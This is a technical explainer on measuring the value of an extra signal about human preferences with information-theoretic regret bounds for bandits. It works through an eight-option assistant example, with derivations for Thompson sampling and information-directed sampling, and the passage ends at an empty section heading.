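# How to measure what an extra signal about human preferences is worth, using information-theoretic regret bounds

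## The quantity to be measured and the ideas it rests on

A recommender, a scheduling assistant or a household robot makes choices for a person whose preferences it does not fully know. It learns by choosing something, observing the person's response and adjusting. Each poor choice leaves the person slightly worse off, and researchers call the accumulated loss regret. A second source of evidence, such as response time or a recording of brain activity, may shorten the learning and so reduce regret. Bayesian regret analysis, which combines the theory of sequential decisions with information theory, gives a way to quantify that reduction.

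A small example can illustrate most of the ideas. An assistant makes 10,000 suggestions to a person, each time choosing one of the same eight options. The person accepts their favourite option 55% of the times it is suggested, and each of the other seven 45% of the time. The assistant knows these two rates but not which option is the favourite. It may receive further evidence besides the acceptances and rejections, and the problem is to work out what that evidence is worth.

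### Beliefs, choices and regret

An action is something the learner can do in one round, here suggesting one option. The reward measures how well the action served the person. It is 1 if the person accepts the suggestion and 0 if they reject it, so an option's mean reward equals its acceptance rate. A problem with a fixed menu and feedback only on the chosen item is called a multi-armed bandit. The preference parameter θ stands for the unknown facts that determine all the mean rewards, and the optimal action A* is the one with the highest mean reward given θ. In the example, θ is the identity of the favourite, so θ and A* are the same. If every option had its own unknown acceptance rate, θ would be a list of eight numbers, but A* would still have only eight possible values.

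The prior is the probability distribution over θ before any evidence comes in. The Bayesian approach, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) describes it, treats the unknown quantity as a draw from a known distribution and optimises the average result over that distribution. The assistant's prior is uniform, 1/8 for each option. The posterior is the distribution after the evidence, calculated with Bayes' rule. If the assistant suggests option 1 and the person accepts, the probability that option 1 is the favourite rises from 0.125 to (1/8 × 0.55) / (1/8 × 0.55 + 7/8 × 0.45) = 0.149. If the person rejects it, the probability falls to 0.105. Learning is slow because a single response changes this probability by only about two percentage points.

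Bayesian regret over T rounds is the expected reward lost against always taking A*, averaged over the prior:

BR(T) = E[ Σₜ ( R(A*) − R(Aₜ) ) ],

where Aₜ is the action in round t and R(·) its reward. Every suggestion other than the favourite costs 0.10 on average. An assistant that chooses at random misses the favourite seven times in eight, so it loses 0.0875 a round, or 875 over 10,000 rounds. An assistant that suggests option 1 every time has the same Bayesian regret: it loses nothing if option 1 happens to be the favourite and 1,000 otherwise, and the average is again 875.

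Thompson sampling, an algorithm from 1933, chooses each action with the probability that it is optimal under current beliefs. A program does this by drawing one value of θ from the posterior and taking the action that would be best if that value were true. In the example, it begins by suggesting each option with probability 1/8, and after that first acceptance it would suggest option 1 with probability 0.149. Sellke and Slivkins (2020), in *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration*, describe it as at or very near the state of the art for bandits, but it is not optimal. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives an example with an extra action that can never pay the most but whose payoff reveals which of the ordinary actions is best. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action, because it has no chance of being optimal, and instead tries the others one at a time.

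### Measuring uncertainty and information

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, connected regret to the standard measures of information theory. The first of these is entropy, which measures how uncertain the learner is about the best action:

H(A*) = −Σₐ P(A* = a) ln P(A* = a).

The entropy is zero when the learner is certain and highest when all options are equally likely, where it equals the logarithm of the number of options. For the assistant, with eight equally likely options, H(A*) = ln 8 = 2.08 nats. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, the same entropy is 3 bits, since one nat is 1.44 bits. If the assistant instead gave option 1 a probability of one half and spread the rest evenly over the other seven, the entropy would be 1.67 nats, or 2.40 bits.

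Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

D(P‖Q) = Σᵧ P(y) ln( P(y)/Q(y) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(P‖Q) is the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of P over Q when the data come from P. If a person accepts one option 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, the KL divergence between the two response distributions is 0.020 nats (0.029 bits) per response, so it takes many responses to tell the options apart.

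Mutual information is the expected fall in entropy from seeing a signal. For an auxiliary channel Z, the extra observation on top of the ordinary feedback Y,

I(A*;Z) = H(A*) − H(A*|Z),

where H(A*|Z) is the average entropy left once Z is known. Suppose Z reports correctly whether the favourite is among options 1–4 or 5–8. Four candidates remain, the entropy drops from ln 8 to ln 4, and I(A*;Z) = ln 2 = 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. The fall is an average: a particular surprising observation can leave the learner less sure than before.

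Mutual information is also the average divergence between the signal's distribution given each possible favourite and its overall distribution. In the assistant's first trial of option 1, for example, the overall chance of an acceptance is 0.4625. The chance is 0.55 if option 1 is the favourite, which gives a divergence of 0.0153 nats, and 0.45 if it is not, which gives 0.0003 nats. Weighting these divergences by 1/8 and 7/8 gives 0.0022 nats (0.0032 bits). The report on the right half carries about 300 times as much information as that response.

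Conditional mutual information, I(A*;Z|Y) = H(A*|Y) − H(A*|Y,Z), measures how much Z tells us about A* once Y is known. If earlier feedback has already settled which half holds the favourite, the report on the halves adds nothing, so I(A*;Z|Y) = 0 even though I(A*;Z) = 1 bit. Knowing Y can also make Z more informative. If Z is a code word for the half that holds the favourite, and Y reveals which code word means which half, Z carries no information about A* on its own but 1 bit given Y. Response times might behave a little like this, since a long pause is hard to interpret without the answer that followed it.

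The chain rule says how such amounts add up:

I(A*;(Y,Z)) = I(A*;Y) + I(A*;Z|Y).

The information in two signals together equals the information in the first plus what the second adds to it. The rule extends to any number of signals, each contributing what it adds to all those before it. Since entropy cannot fall below zero, the sum can never exceed H(A*), so no amount of feedback can give the assistant more than 3 bits of information about the favourite.

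Processing a signal cannot increase its information about A*, a result known as the data-processing inequality. If Z′ is a function of Z, then I(A*;Z′) ≤ I(A*;Z), with equality when the function is reversible. The inequality also holds when Z′ is Z plus noise unrelated to θ. For example, if noise makes the report on the halves right only 80% of the time, its information falls from 0.69 nats to 0.19 nats (0.28 bits). Sorting response times into "fast" and "slow" may also lose information but cannot add any.

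The information ratio connects these measures to reward, which none of them includes. It is the square of a round's expected regret divided by the information gained in that round.

### The value of the channel

A policy is a rule that turns everything observed so far into the next choice. The value of the channel is the lowest Bayesian regret that any policy can reach without Z, minus the lowest that any policy can reach with Z, under the same prior and horizon:

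V(Z) = min BR(T) without Z − min BR(T) with Z.

The expected reward from always taking A* appears in both terms and cancels, so V(Z) equals the gain in the highest achievable reward. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the value of information as the change in achievable return, not the return of the policy the learner follows.

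For a single round, the value of the report can be calculated exactly. Without Z, every option has the same expected loss, 0.0875. After a correct report on the halves, the assistant picks any of the four remaining options and its expected loss falls to 0.075, so the report is worth 0.0125. Over 10,000 rounds, the report would save 125 for an assistant that kept choosing at random. An assistant that also learns from responses needs a different calculation. For a given prior, its best strategy is the solution to a well-defined optimisation problem, which *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2013) calls "merely a computational problem". The computation is usually infeasible, which is why bounds are of interest. Even here, where the posterior depends only on acceptances minus rejections for each option, the possible combinations of eight such numbers over 10,000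 rounds are far too many to enumerate.

V(Z) cannot be negative. The learner can ignore Z, so every policy available without Z is still available with it, and a minimum over a larger set of policies cannot be higher. This assumes that Z is free, that collecting it does not change the rewards, and that it does not replace any ordinary feedback. David Blackwell proved a more general result in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that three conditions on a pair of experiments are equivalent: one is a noisy version of the other; every strategy possible with the noisier experiment is possible with the cleaner one; and every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever the prior and loss, weakly prefers the cleaner one. Ordinary feedback alone is a noisy version of ordinary feedback plus Z, because it is what remains when Z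 is discarded.

Blackwell's guarantee assumes a decision-maker who picks the best action at every posterior, which a fixed algorithm may not do. Iqbal and Rainforth (2026), in *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, show when the guarantee holds for rules that map a posterior to an action. Let r(b) be the rule's expected loss when the posterior is b. More informative data never raise the expected loss, whatever the experiment, if and only if r is concave. Evidence can move the posterior in different directions, but the average posterior equals the prior. If r is concave, its average over the possible posteriors is therefore no higher than its value at the prior. Where r curves upwards, some signal raises the expected loss.

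Thompson sampling can fail this test. Suppose there is one round with two options. Option B pays 0.1 for certain, and option A has a mean of 0.9, 0.2 or 0, each with probability 1/3. A is better in two of the three cases, so Thompson sampling picks it with probability 2/3, and its expected regret is 0.122. Now suppose Z reveals whether A's mean is 0.2. If it is, Thompson sampling always picks A, but gains only 0.1 over B. If it isn't, A's mean is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0, so Thompson sampling picks A only half the time and often misses the large payoff. Its expected regret rises to 0.150. An optimal agent picks A with or without the signal, so its expected regret is 0.033 either way. Z therefore carries 0.17 nats of information about A*, but in this one round it doesn't help the optimal agent and it makes Thompson sampling worse.

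Several results show that extra data does not hurt particular algorithms, but they apply only in narrow settings. Sellke and Slivkins prove that the expected reward of Thompson sampling does not fall as ordinary samples accumulate, but their proof needs acceptance-or-rejection rewards, feedback only on the chosen option, and options whose means are independent under the prior. It does not cover an auxiliary channel, which provides a different sort of evidence. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, call an algorithm side-information monotonic if observations from other users never reduce what it earns for a given user. They point out that not all algorithms have such properties, and show that Thompson sampling does when one option is safe and the other has just two possible means. *Competing Bandits* (2020) proves that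 more data can only improve the choice in a given round under the greedy rule, which always takes the option with the highest posterior mean, but that rule does not explore.

In the eight-option example the options are not independent, since exactly one of them is the favourite. Thompson sampling still passes the concavity test for a single round, because its expected loss is the concave function 0.1 × (1 − Σₐ bₐ²), where bₐ is the posterior probability that option a is the favourite. Over 10,000 rounds the test is inconclusive, because Z also changes which options the algorithm tries and therefore what it learns. The fall in Thompson sampling's regret when Z becomes available is therefore a different quantity from V(Z), and may be larger or smaller.

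### When the signal comes

The same device can supply evidence in three arrangements, and each needs its own calculation.

The signal may come once, before learning begins, as with a questionnaire or a single recording session. The learner then starts from a better-informed prior, and learning proceeds as before. In *On Bits and Bandits*, Shufaro, Merlis and colleagues (2024) consider two agents at the same task, one of which has already played many rounds and incurred regret. They ask how many bits of outside information the other agent needs to catch up without incurring the same regret.

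The signal may also come with every round, as a response time accompanies every answer. A response time comes after the learner's choice, so it helps only with later choices. In *Bandit Problems with Side Observations*, Wang, Kulkarni and Poor study a learner that instead sees the extra observation before each choice and can use it at once. *Adaptive Sequential Experiments with Unknown Information Arrival Processes* (2019) treats auxiliary observations that arrive at times the learner cannot predict, and proves that a form of Thompson sampling that updates on them has regret that grows at the best possible rate.

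Finally, the learner may have to request the signal, and each request uses up money, effort or the person's patience. An optimal agent can decline to ask, so the option to ask has a value of at least zero even after subtracting what the requests use up. Thompson sampling may never use that option. In a toy spam filter from *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019), the learner can either label an email, which brings no feedback, or accept a small loss to see the true label. Thompson sampling never asks for the true label, so it never learns and loses the same amount on average in every round.

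### What the calculation needs

Russo and Van Roy separate "hard knowledge", the possibilities a learner considers, from "soft knowledge", the probabilities it assigns to them. Hard knowledge is the model class, the set of reward functions and observation distributions that the learner treats as possible. In the example, the model class has eight members, one for each possible favourite. The horizon and the algorithm bring the number of inputs to the calculation to five.

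| Input | What it specifies | In the eight-option example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Probability of each θ before any evidence | 1/8 for each option; H(A*) = 2.08 nats = 3 bits |
| Reward model | Distribution of rewards for each action, given θ | Acceptance with probability 0.55 for the favourite, 0.45 for the other seven |
| Signal model | Distribution of Z given θ, when Z comes, and its price | For instance, one free report on the halves, right 80% of the time |
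| Horizon | Number of rounds T | 10,000; random choice loses 875 |
| Algorithm | The policy whose regret counts | The best possible policy for V(Z); Thompson sampling for a learner one could run |

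## From information gained to a bound on regret

An upper bound on regret limits what an extra signal can be worth, even when the best policy is infeasible to compute. If Thompson sampling's regret over T rounds is at most B, the best policy's regret is also at most B, so no extra signal can reduce it by more than B. Russo and Van Roy derived such a bound from the learner's initial uncertainty about the best action and the regret it incurs for each unit of information it gains.

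### The information ratio

Let Eₜ be an expectation under the learner's beliefs at the start of round t, and Iₜ the mutual information under the same beliefs. The expected regret in the round is

Δₜ = Eₜ[ R(A*) − R(Aₜ) ],

and the expected information gain about the optimal action is

gₜ = Iₜ( A*; (Aₜ, Yₜ) ).

The information ratio is Γₜ = Δₜ² / gₜ. In the assistant's first round, Δ₁ is 0.0875 and g₁ is 0.0022 nats, so Γ₁ is about 3.5. Any policy would have the same ratio in that round, because the eight options look identical until the person has responded to one.

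A small ratio means the learner can expect high regret in a round only if it also expects to learn a lot. *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes the ratio as roughly the cost per bit of information about the optimum, although the cost here is squared regret.

Regret is squared because small differences are disproportionately hard to detect. Suppose the person accepted their favourite 50% of the time instead of 55%, halving its lead over the other options. A random suggestion would lose half as much on average, but the response would carry only about a quarter of the information. Regret divided by information would double, while squared regret divided by information would stay at about 3.5.

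The ratio is infinite when the learner's expected regret is positive but its expected information gain is zero, as with Thompson sampling in the toy spam filter. In that case, the argument below gives no bound.

### The derivation

The proof takes five short steps. The first rewrites each round's regret through the ratio. Since Δₜ² = Γₜgₜ,

BR(T) = E[ Σₜ Δₜ ] = E[ Σₜ √(Γₜ gₜ) ].

Now suppose that Γₜ never exceeds some constant Γ, whatever the learner has observed. The constant then comes out of the sum:

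BR(T) ≤ √Γ · E[ Σₜ √gₜ ].

The third step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which implies that the sum of T square roots is at most the square root of T times the sum of the numbers under the roots. The same holds after averaging over everything that might happen:

E[ Σₜ √gₜ ] ≤ √( T · E[ Σₜ gₜ ] ).

The chain rule then adds up the gains. Each gₜ is what round t contributes beyond all earlier rounds, so the expected total is the information in the whole history:

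E[ Σₜ gₜ ] = I(A*; history) = H(A*) − H(A*|history).

Finally, the entropy left at the end cannot be negative, so the total is at most H(A*). Putting the steps together gives

BR(T) ≤ √( Γ · H(A*) · T ).

The learner has a limited amount to learn, and the information ratio limits its regret while learning it. The Cauchy–Schwarz step makes the bound depend on the horizon, because the same amount of information can come with more total regret if the learner gathers it slowly over many rounds.

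The same steps work for policies other than Thompson sampling. Russo and Van Roy (2018), in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling*, state the bound for any policy, replacing the constant Γ with the average expected ratio over the T rounds. Some policies have a very high average. An assistant that keeps choosing at random loses 0.0875 in every round, but once it is nearly sure of the favourite, it learns almost nothing from further responses, so its ratio grows without limit. Information-directed sampling (IDS), the algorithm they propose, chooses the distribution over actions that minimizes the ratio in each round.

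### Ceilings on the ratio

Calculating the bound requires an upper limit on Γ that holds in every round. Russo and Van Roy prove several for Thompson sampling when rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner observes the reward of the action it takes.

The most general ceiling is K/2 for K actions. It allows for the worst case, in which trying one action reveals nothing about the others and the learner may have to try them all. If the mean reward is a linear function of d known features of each action, the ceiling is d/2, however many actions there are, because each response also helps the learner predict responses to actions with similar features. If the learner sees what every action would have yielded, the ceiling is 1/2. It then learns the same amount from any choice, so it doesn't need to experiment.

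The three ceilings give quite different bounds for eight equally likely options over 10,000 rounds:

| What the learner can infer from one round | Ceiling on Γ | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly nothing about the other options | K/2 = 4 | 288 |
| Something about all options, through d = 2 features | d/2 = 1 | 144 |
| The outcome of every option | 1/2 | 102 |

A device that showed the assistant how the person would have responded to all eight options would therefore cut the bound from 288 to 102, without changing the assistant's initial uncertainty. Features make a much larger difference when there are more actions. For 1,000 equally likely films and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 5,877 under the general ceiling and 416 with five features.

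Another ceiling applies to a learner that picks m of d items at once, earns their average reward and sees each item's outcome separately. If the outcomes are independent under the learner's current beliefs, this ceiling is d/(2m²), which is 1 for two items out of eight. If the learner saw only the average in that example, the linear ceiling of 4 would apply.

### Proving the general ceiling

The proof of K/2 depends on Pinsker's inequality, which uses the divergence D(P‖Q) to bound how much a quantity's mean can differ between distributions P and Q. If the quantity has a range of at most 1, the means differ by at most √(½ D(P‖Q)). In the example, the divergence between a 55% and a 46.25% chance of acceptance is 0.01534 nats. The bound is therefore 0.0876, and the actual difference is 0.0875.

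Let b(a) be the current probability that action a is optimal, μ(a) its expected reward under current beliefs, and μ(a|j) its expected reward if action j is the optimal one. Thompson sampling chooses a with probability b(a), so its expected reward is Σₐ b(a)μ(a). The expected reward of the optimal action is Σₐ b(a)μ(a|a). Subtracting one from the other gives

Δ = Σₐ b(a) [ μ(a|a) − μ(a) ].

Regret is therefore the average amount by which learning that an action is optimal would raise its expected reward. The information gain has a similar form, since mutual information is an average divergence:

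g = Σₐ Σⱼ b(a) b(j) D( P(Yₐ | A* = j) ‖ P(Yₐ) ),

where Yₐ is the feedback from action a. Three inequalities connect the two expressions. Cauchy–Schwarz, applied to a sum of K terms, gives

Δ² ≤ K Σₐ b(a)² [ μ(a|a) − μ(a) ]².

The right-hand side covers only the cases in which the chosen action is the optimal one. Adding the other cases can only increase it, because every term is a square:

Δ² ≤ K Σₐ Σⱼ b(a) b(j) [ μ(a|j) − μ(a) ]².

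By Pinsker's inequality, each squared difference is at most half the matching divergence. The double sum is therefore at most g/2, so Δ² ≤ (K/2)g and Γ ≤ K/2.

In the example, the actual first-round ratio is 3.5, below the ceiling of 4, mostly because the first inequality omits cases in which the suggested option is not the favourite. Those cases contribute about one eighth of the 0.0022 nats in the first response, and without them the ratio would be 3.99. Pinsker's inequality accounts for the remaining 0.01.

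For linear rewards, Russo and Van Roy put the same differences into a K × K matrix with entries √(b(i)b(j)) [μ(i|j) − μ(i)]. The sum of its diagonal is Δ, and by Pinsker's inequality the sum of its squared entries is at most g/2. For any square matrix, the square of the diagonal sum is at most the rank (the number of linearly independent columns) times the sum of squared entries. So Γ is at most half the rank, which is at most d/2 when there are d features.

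The matrix argument also tightens the general ceiling a little. The average of μ(i|j) over j, weighted by b(j), is μ(i), so the matrix's columns, weighted by √b(j), add up to zero. The rank is therefore at most K − 1, which means Γ is at most (K − 1)/2. With eight options, this ceiling is 3.5, almost exactly the ratio in the first round, and the regret bound falls from 288 to 270.

### The bound for the eight-option assistant

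With the usual ceiling of K/2, the assistant's bound is √(4 × 2.08 × 10,000), or about 288. Random choice would lose 875, so Thompson sampling is guaranteed to avoid at least two thirds of that loss on average. The bound also limits V(Z), because the best policy's regret is at most 288 without the channel and cannot fall below zero with it. Even a perfectly accurate free signal about this person's favourite can therefore add at most 288 acceptances over 10,000 suggestions.

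The bound is less useful over shorter horizons. At 1,000 rounds it is about 91, while random choice loses only 87.5. The bound grows with the square root of the horizon and the loss from random choice grows linearly, and the two cross at about 1,086 rounds. Before that point, the bound does not show that Thompson sampling beats random choice, although it may well do so.

The bound also does not depend on the size of the favourite's lead. If the person accepted the favourite 47% of the time and the other options 45%, random choice would have a regret of 175 over 10,000 rounds, and the bound would still be 288. If the rates were 95% and 5%, a few dozen responses would usually identify the favourite, but the bound would still be 288. It is calculated only from the number of options, the prior and the horizon, so it has to hold for the least favourable lead.

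The bound depends on the prior. When option 1 has a probability of one half of being the favourite and the other seven share the rest equally, the entropy is 1.67 nats and the bound is 258. Russo and Van Roy note that the bound goes to zero as the learner becomes certain of the best action, but it may do so slowly. If option 1 has a 99% chance of being the favourite, the bound is still 55, whereas an assistant that always suggests option 1 loses only 10 on average.

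Much of the slack comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz step over rounds. That step is exact only if the learner gains the same amount of information in every round, which here would be 2.08/10,000, or 0.0002 nats. The first response alone provides about ten times that much information. Once the assistant has mostly identified the favourite, it learns little and incurs little regret, but the bound does not account for this timing.

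Stopping before that step keeps more of the detail. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) bounds the sum of the squared one-round regrets, over an unlimited number of rounds, by 2Kσ²H(A*). Here σ limits how widely rewards scatter. For rewards between 0 and 1 it is at most 1/2, which gives (K/2)H(A*) again. For the assistant, this bound is 8.3. Each round with an expected regret of 0.05 or more adds at least 0.0025 to the sum, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 3,327, even if the assistant makes suggestions forever.

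### Why the target is the best action

The same derivation works if the learner counts information about θ instead of A*, but the last step then gives H(θ) instead of H(A*). H(θ) is never smaller than H(A*), because θ determines which action is best. The two are equal in the eight-option example. If each option instead had its own acceptance rate, equally likely to be any of ten values, H(θ) would be 8 ln 10 = 18.4 nats, while H(A*) would still be at most 2.08. With the ceiling of K/2, the regret bound would then be 858 using θ and at most 288 using A*.

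The choice of target also affects how an information-seeking learner behaves. Russo and Van Roy illustrate this with a shop that may show a customer any subset of n products. The customer picks the one she likes best and leaves a review equal to its value to her. Her favourite is worth 1, the next 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, but the shop does not know the order. Showing everything always lets her choose her favourite, so the best action is known from the start and H(A*) is zero. With eight products, H(θ) is ln(8!) = 10.6 nats, or 15.3 bits.

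A learner that gives enough weight to information about θ begins by showing everything and finds out which product she likes best. It then withholds that product to find the second best, earning 1/2 instead of 1, and next withholds both. It continues until the information no longer outweighs the loss in reward. A learner that gives weight to information about A* instead would show everything in every round.

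The same point applies to an auxiliary channel. A recording that revealed the customer's full ranking would carry 15.3 bits about her preferences but be worth nothing to the shop. The amount of information in a signal doesn't indicate its value unless we specify what the information is about.

Even A* can be too detailed a target. Identifying the best of a thousand nearly identical options takes a lot of information and gains little reward. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) notes that H(A*) can grow without limit as the number of actions increases. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that when actions are related, a learner can achieve low regret by learning a coarse approximation of θ, which contains far less information than θ.

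### Other measures of information

With a uniform prior, H(A*) = ln K and the bound becomes √(½KT ln K). The factor ln K comes from using Shannon entropy, the measure behind mutual information. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* removes it by using a form of Tsallis entropy instead, which here is 2Σₐ√b(a) up to a constant. With this entropy, the ratio for Thompson sampling is at most √K, the total fall in entropy is at most 2√K, and the bound is √(2KT).

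The new bound is lower than the earlier one only when there are at least 55 options. For the eight-option assistant, the new bound is 400 and the earlier one is 288. Part of the difference comes from rounding the largest possible fall in Tsallis entropy up from 2√K − 2 to 2√K. Without that rounding the new bound is 322, which is still higher.

*A Bit Better?* (Devraj, Van Roy and Xu, 2021) examines whether the better bound for large K reflects better performance. It compares two versions of IDS, one using Shannon entropy and the other Tsallis entropy, on problems of the same form as the running example. With 100 options and two million rounds, the two bounds differ by about 1,500. In 160 simulated runs, the difference in regret between the two versions was within statistical error, and both did better than Thompson sampling. Simulations with 40, 50 and 80 options gave similar results, as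 did a second set in which each option's success rate was drawn independently from a uniform distribution.

Their explanation is that the ratio started near its ceiling and then fell steadily, whereas the standard proof applies the ceiling to every round. Devraj and colleagues also show that no proof using a single ceiling for all rounds can remove the factor ln K, because in some of these problems the Shannon ratio in the first round is at least K/20 for every policy.

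When they allowed for the fall over time, they used Shannon entropy to obtain a bound of 6√(2KT) for Thompson sampling on this family of problems. The bound has no logarithm, but its constant is large. For the assistant it is 2,400, which is more than the loss from random choice, and it is smaller than √(½KT ln K) only when there are more than e¹⁴⁴ options. It remained open whether a bound of this order can be proved from the Shannon ratio for every prior.

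Devraj and colleagues found one kind of problem in which IDS clearly works better with Shannon entropy than with Tsallis entropy. The first option is the favourite with probability one half, and the others share the remaining probability equally. In each round the learner can name a set of options and find out whether the favourite is in it. With Shannon entropy, IDS first checks whether option 1 is the favourite, then keeps halving the remaining candidates. With Tsallis entropy and at least five options, it starts with a less efficient query and takes more rounds on average. Thompson sampling tests one option at a time, so the number of rounds it needs grows in proportion to the number of options. Devraj and colleagues also looked for a problem in which the Tsallis version was clearly better, but did not find one.

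When a person has a modest number of options, there is little reason to give up mutual information. It gives the lower bound in the example, and the chain rule makes it easy to separate what a channel adds from what ordinary feedback already provides.

### Nats and bits

The constant ½ in Pinsker's inequality is correct only for natural logarithms, and so are the ceilings K/2, d/2 and 1/2 derived from it. The entropy in the bound must therefore be in nats. Using the assistant's 3 bits instead of 2.08 nats gives √(4 × 3 × 10,000) = 346, which is 20% too high.

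The opposite mistake is more serious because it makes the bound too low. In bits, the information in the first response is 0.0032 and the ratio is 2.4. Combining that ratio with an entropy of 2.08 nats gives a bound of 224, when the consistent figure is 269. The false bound might make a signal appear less valuable than it could be.

One can work in bits throughout by multiplying each ceiling by ln 2. The ceiling of 4 becomes 2.77, and the regret bound is again √(2.77 × 3 × 10,000) ≈ 288.

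Papers differ in the unit of information they use. Shufaro and colleagues use base-2 logarithms unless they state otherwise. Many of their results leave constants unspecified, so the unit matters only when a reader puts numbers in. Russo and Van Roy describe regret "per-bit" of information, but their numerical upper bounds require information to be measured in nats.

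## Choosing the prior and the model class

Suppose the assistant starts 90% sure that option 1 is the favourite and spreads the other 10% equally over the remaining seven. H(A*) falls from 2.08 nats to 0.52 nats (0.75 bits), and the bound over 10,000 rounds falls from 288 to 144. The person, the options and the signal are the same, but any signal can now take less regret off the bound.

With a prior this confident, a simpler argument gives an even lower limit. An assistant that always suggests option 1 has a one in ten chance of losing 1,000 because option 1 is not the favourite, so it loses 100 on average. The best policy loses no more than that, so no signal can be worth more than 100. This simpler limit is the lower of the two whenever option 1 has a probability above about 82%, so calculating both is useful.

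Shufaro and colleagues prove lower bounds on regret for algorithms that meet certain conditions. These bounds also grow with the square root of H(A*), so the prior's influence isn't a side effect of how the upper bound works. Anyone who estimates a signal's value therefore has to justify the prior as well.

### Unrelated options and options with features

The model class with the fewest assumptions gives each of K options its own acceptance rate and assumes no connection between the rates. It requires only that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the rates stay fixed. For this class, the information ratio is at most K/2.

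The running example also assumes that the assistant knows the two rates are 55% and 45%. The bound does not use those figures, so it is still 288 if the assistant instead treats each rate as an independent draw from a uniform distribution.

In the linear class, θ is a list of weights on the d known features, and the ceiling is d/2 instead of K/2. Linearity is a strong assumption. If someone likes spicy food and desserts but can't stand spicy desserts, no pair of weights on "spicy" and "dessert" describes her preferences. The learner needs a third feature for the combination.

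A common prior for the weights is a Gaussian, whose width has to be chosen. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) bounds the regret of Thompson sampling by the sum of two terms. The first is the regret from initial exploration, which is proportional to d times the square root of the prior's total variance. The second is of order σd√T, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and does not depend on the prior's width apart from logarithmic factors. Making the prior ten times wider multiplies the first term by ten and hardly changes the second, so over a long horizon, choosing too wide a prior increases the bound by only a small fraction.

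### Logistic choice

People often reveal what they want by choosing between two things, such as a new route and the usual one. The usual model for such choices is logistic:

P(accept a) = exp(β⟨a,θ⟩) / (1 + exp(β⟨a,θ⟩)).

The vector a lists how the proposal differs from the alternative on each of d features, and θ lists how much the person cares about each feature. The product ⟨a,θ⟩ is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The slope β measures how consistent the person is. When β is near zero, her choices are almost coin flips, and when it is large, she nearly always picks what she prefers.

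*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* proves that the information ratio is at most (9/2)d/α², whatever the slope. The constant α measures how well the available proposals cover the possible preferences:

α = min over θ of ( max over a of ⟨a,θ⟩ ).

Each possible θ has a proposal that matches it best, and α is the worst of these best matches. Since the lists have length at most 1, α cannot exceed 1. It equals 1 when every possible θ has length 1 and the menu includes a proposal pointing in the same direction as each one.

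In an example with two features, a person's preferences may point in any direction. With eight evenly spaced proposals, the worst case is a preference halfway between two of them, 22.5 degrees from each, so α is 0.92 and the ceiling is 10.5. With four proposals, α is 0.71 and the ceiling rises to 18. With two opposite proposals, α is zero and there is no ceiling.

The resulting bound on regret is

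BR(T) ≤ (3d/α) √( T ln √(3 + 6βT/d) ).

With two features, α = 1, β = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound is 1,362. Choosing at random would give a regret of about 2,311 if all directions are equally likely. Raising β to 10 increases the bound by 11%, to 1,507. Nearly all earlier bounds for this model contained a factor of e^β, which grows about 8,100-fold over the same range, even though a higher β makes choices more consistent and so ought to make learning easier.

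The logistic ceiling improves on the general ceiling of K/2 only when the number of options, K, exceeds 9d/α², which is 18 for two features with α = 1. The factor of 9/2 in the logistic ceiling may be larger than necessary. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions*, Dong and Van Roy calculated a closely related ratio for randomly generated logistic problems with 2 to 20 features and slopes from 0.1 to 100, and every value was below d/2. If d/2 turned out to be the true ceiling, the regret bound would fall by a factor of about three.

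Both the ceiling and the bound assume that the learner knows β and that the reward is the acceptance itself. They do not directly cover a survey that asks people to compare two items only to learn their preferences, because neither answer gives more reward than the other.

### Preferences that depend on the context

The best suggestion may depend on context, such as the time of day or who else is in the room. *Lifting the Information Ratio* (Neu, Olkhovskaya and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best action, A*, is then a poor learning target. In the paper's example, one action always gives a bad result, but the exact size of the loss reveals which action is best in the current context. A learner that keeps taking this action has a low information ratio because it gains plenty of information about the current best action. But it learns nothing about other contexts, and its regret grows in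 proportion to the number of rounds.

Their remedy is to count information about θ instead of the current best action. This "lifted" ratio is

ρₜ = Δₜ² / Iₜ(θ; Yₜ),

where the information is conditional on the context and the chosen action. For Thompson sampling with acceptance-or-rejection feedback, Neu and colleagues prove that it is at most 2K for K unrelated actions, and at most d/2 when the mean reward is linear in d features of the action and context. The regret is then at most √(ρ · H(θ) · T), where ρ is the ceiling. If θ has N possible values, the bound for unrelated actions is √(2KT ln N).

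Suppose people come in ten equally likely types, and a person's type determines which of eight options is best in every context. The regret bound over 10,000 rounds is 607, regardless of the number of contexts. If an assistant ignored the types and learned each context from scratch, its bound would be 288 times the square root of the number of contexts. This is below 607 for up to four contexts and above it for five or more, reaching 2,884 with 100 contexts.

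The contexts may arrive in any order and may depend on what happened earlier, but they must not depend on θ except through those earlier events. If a person opens the app in the evening because of what she likes, the time of day is evidence about her preferences, and the calculation should treat it as a signal.

When θ is continuous, its entropy is usually infinite. Neu and colleagues handle this by grouping similar values of θ together, provided that a small change in θ changes the log-probability of each response only slightly. The logistic bound above relies on a similar grouping.

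### Very many options

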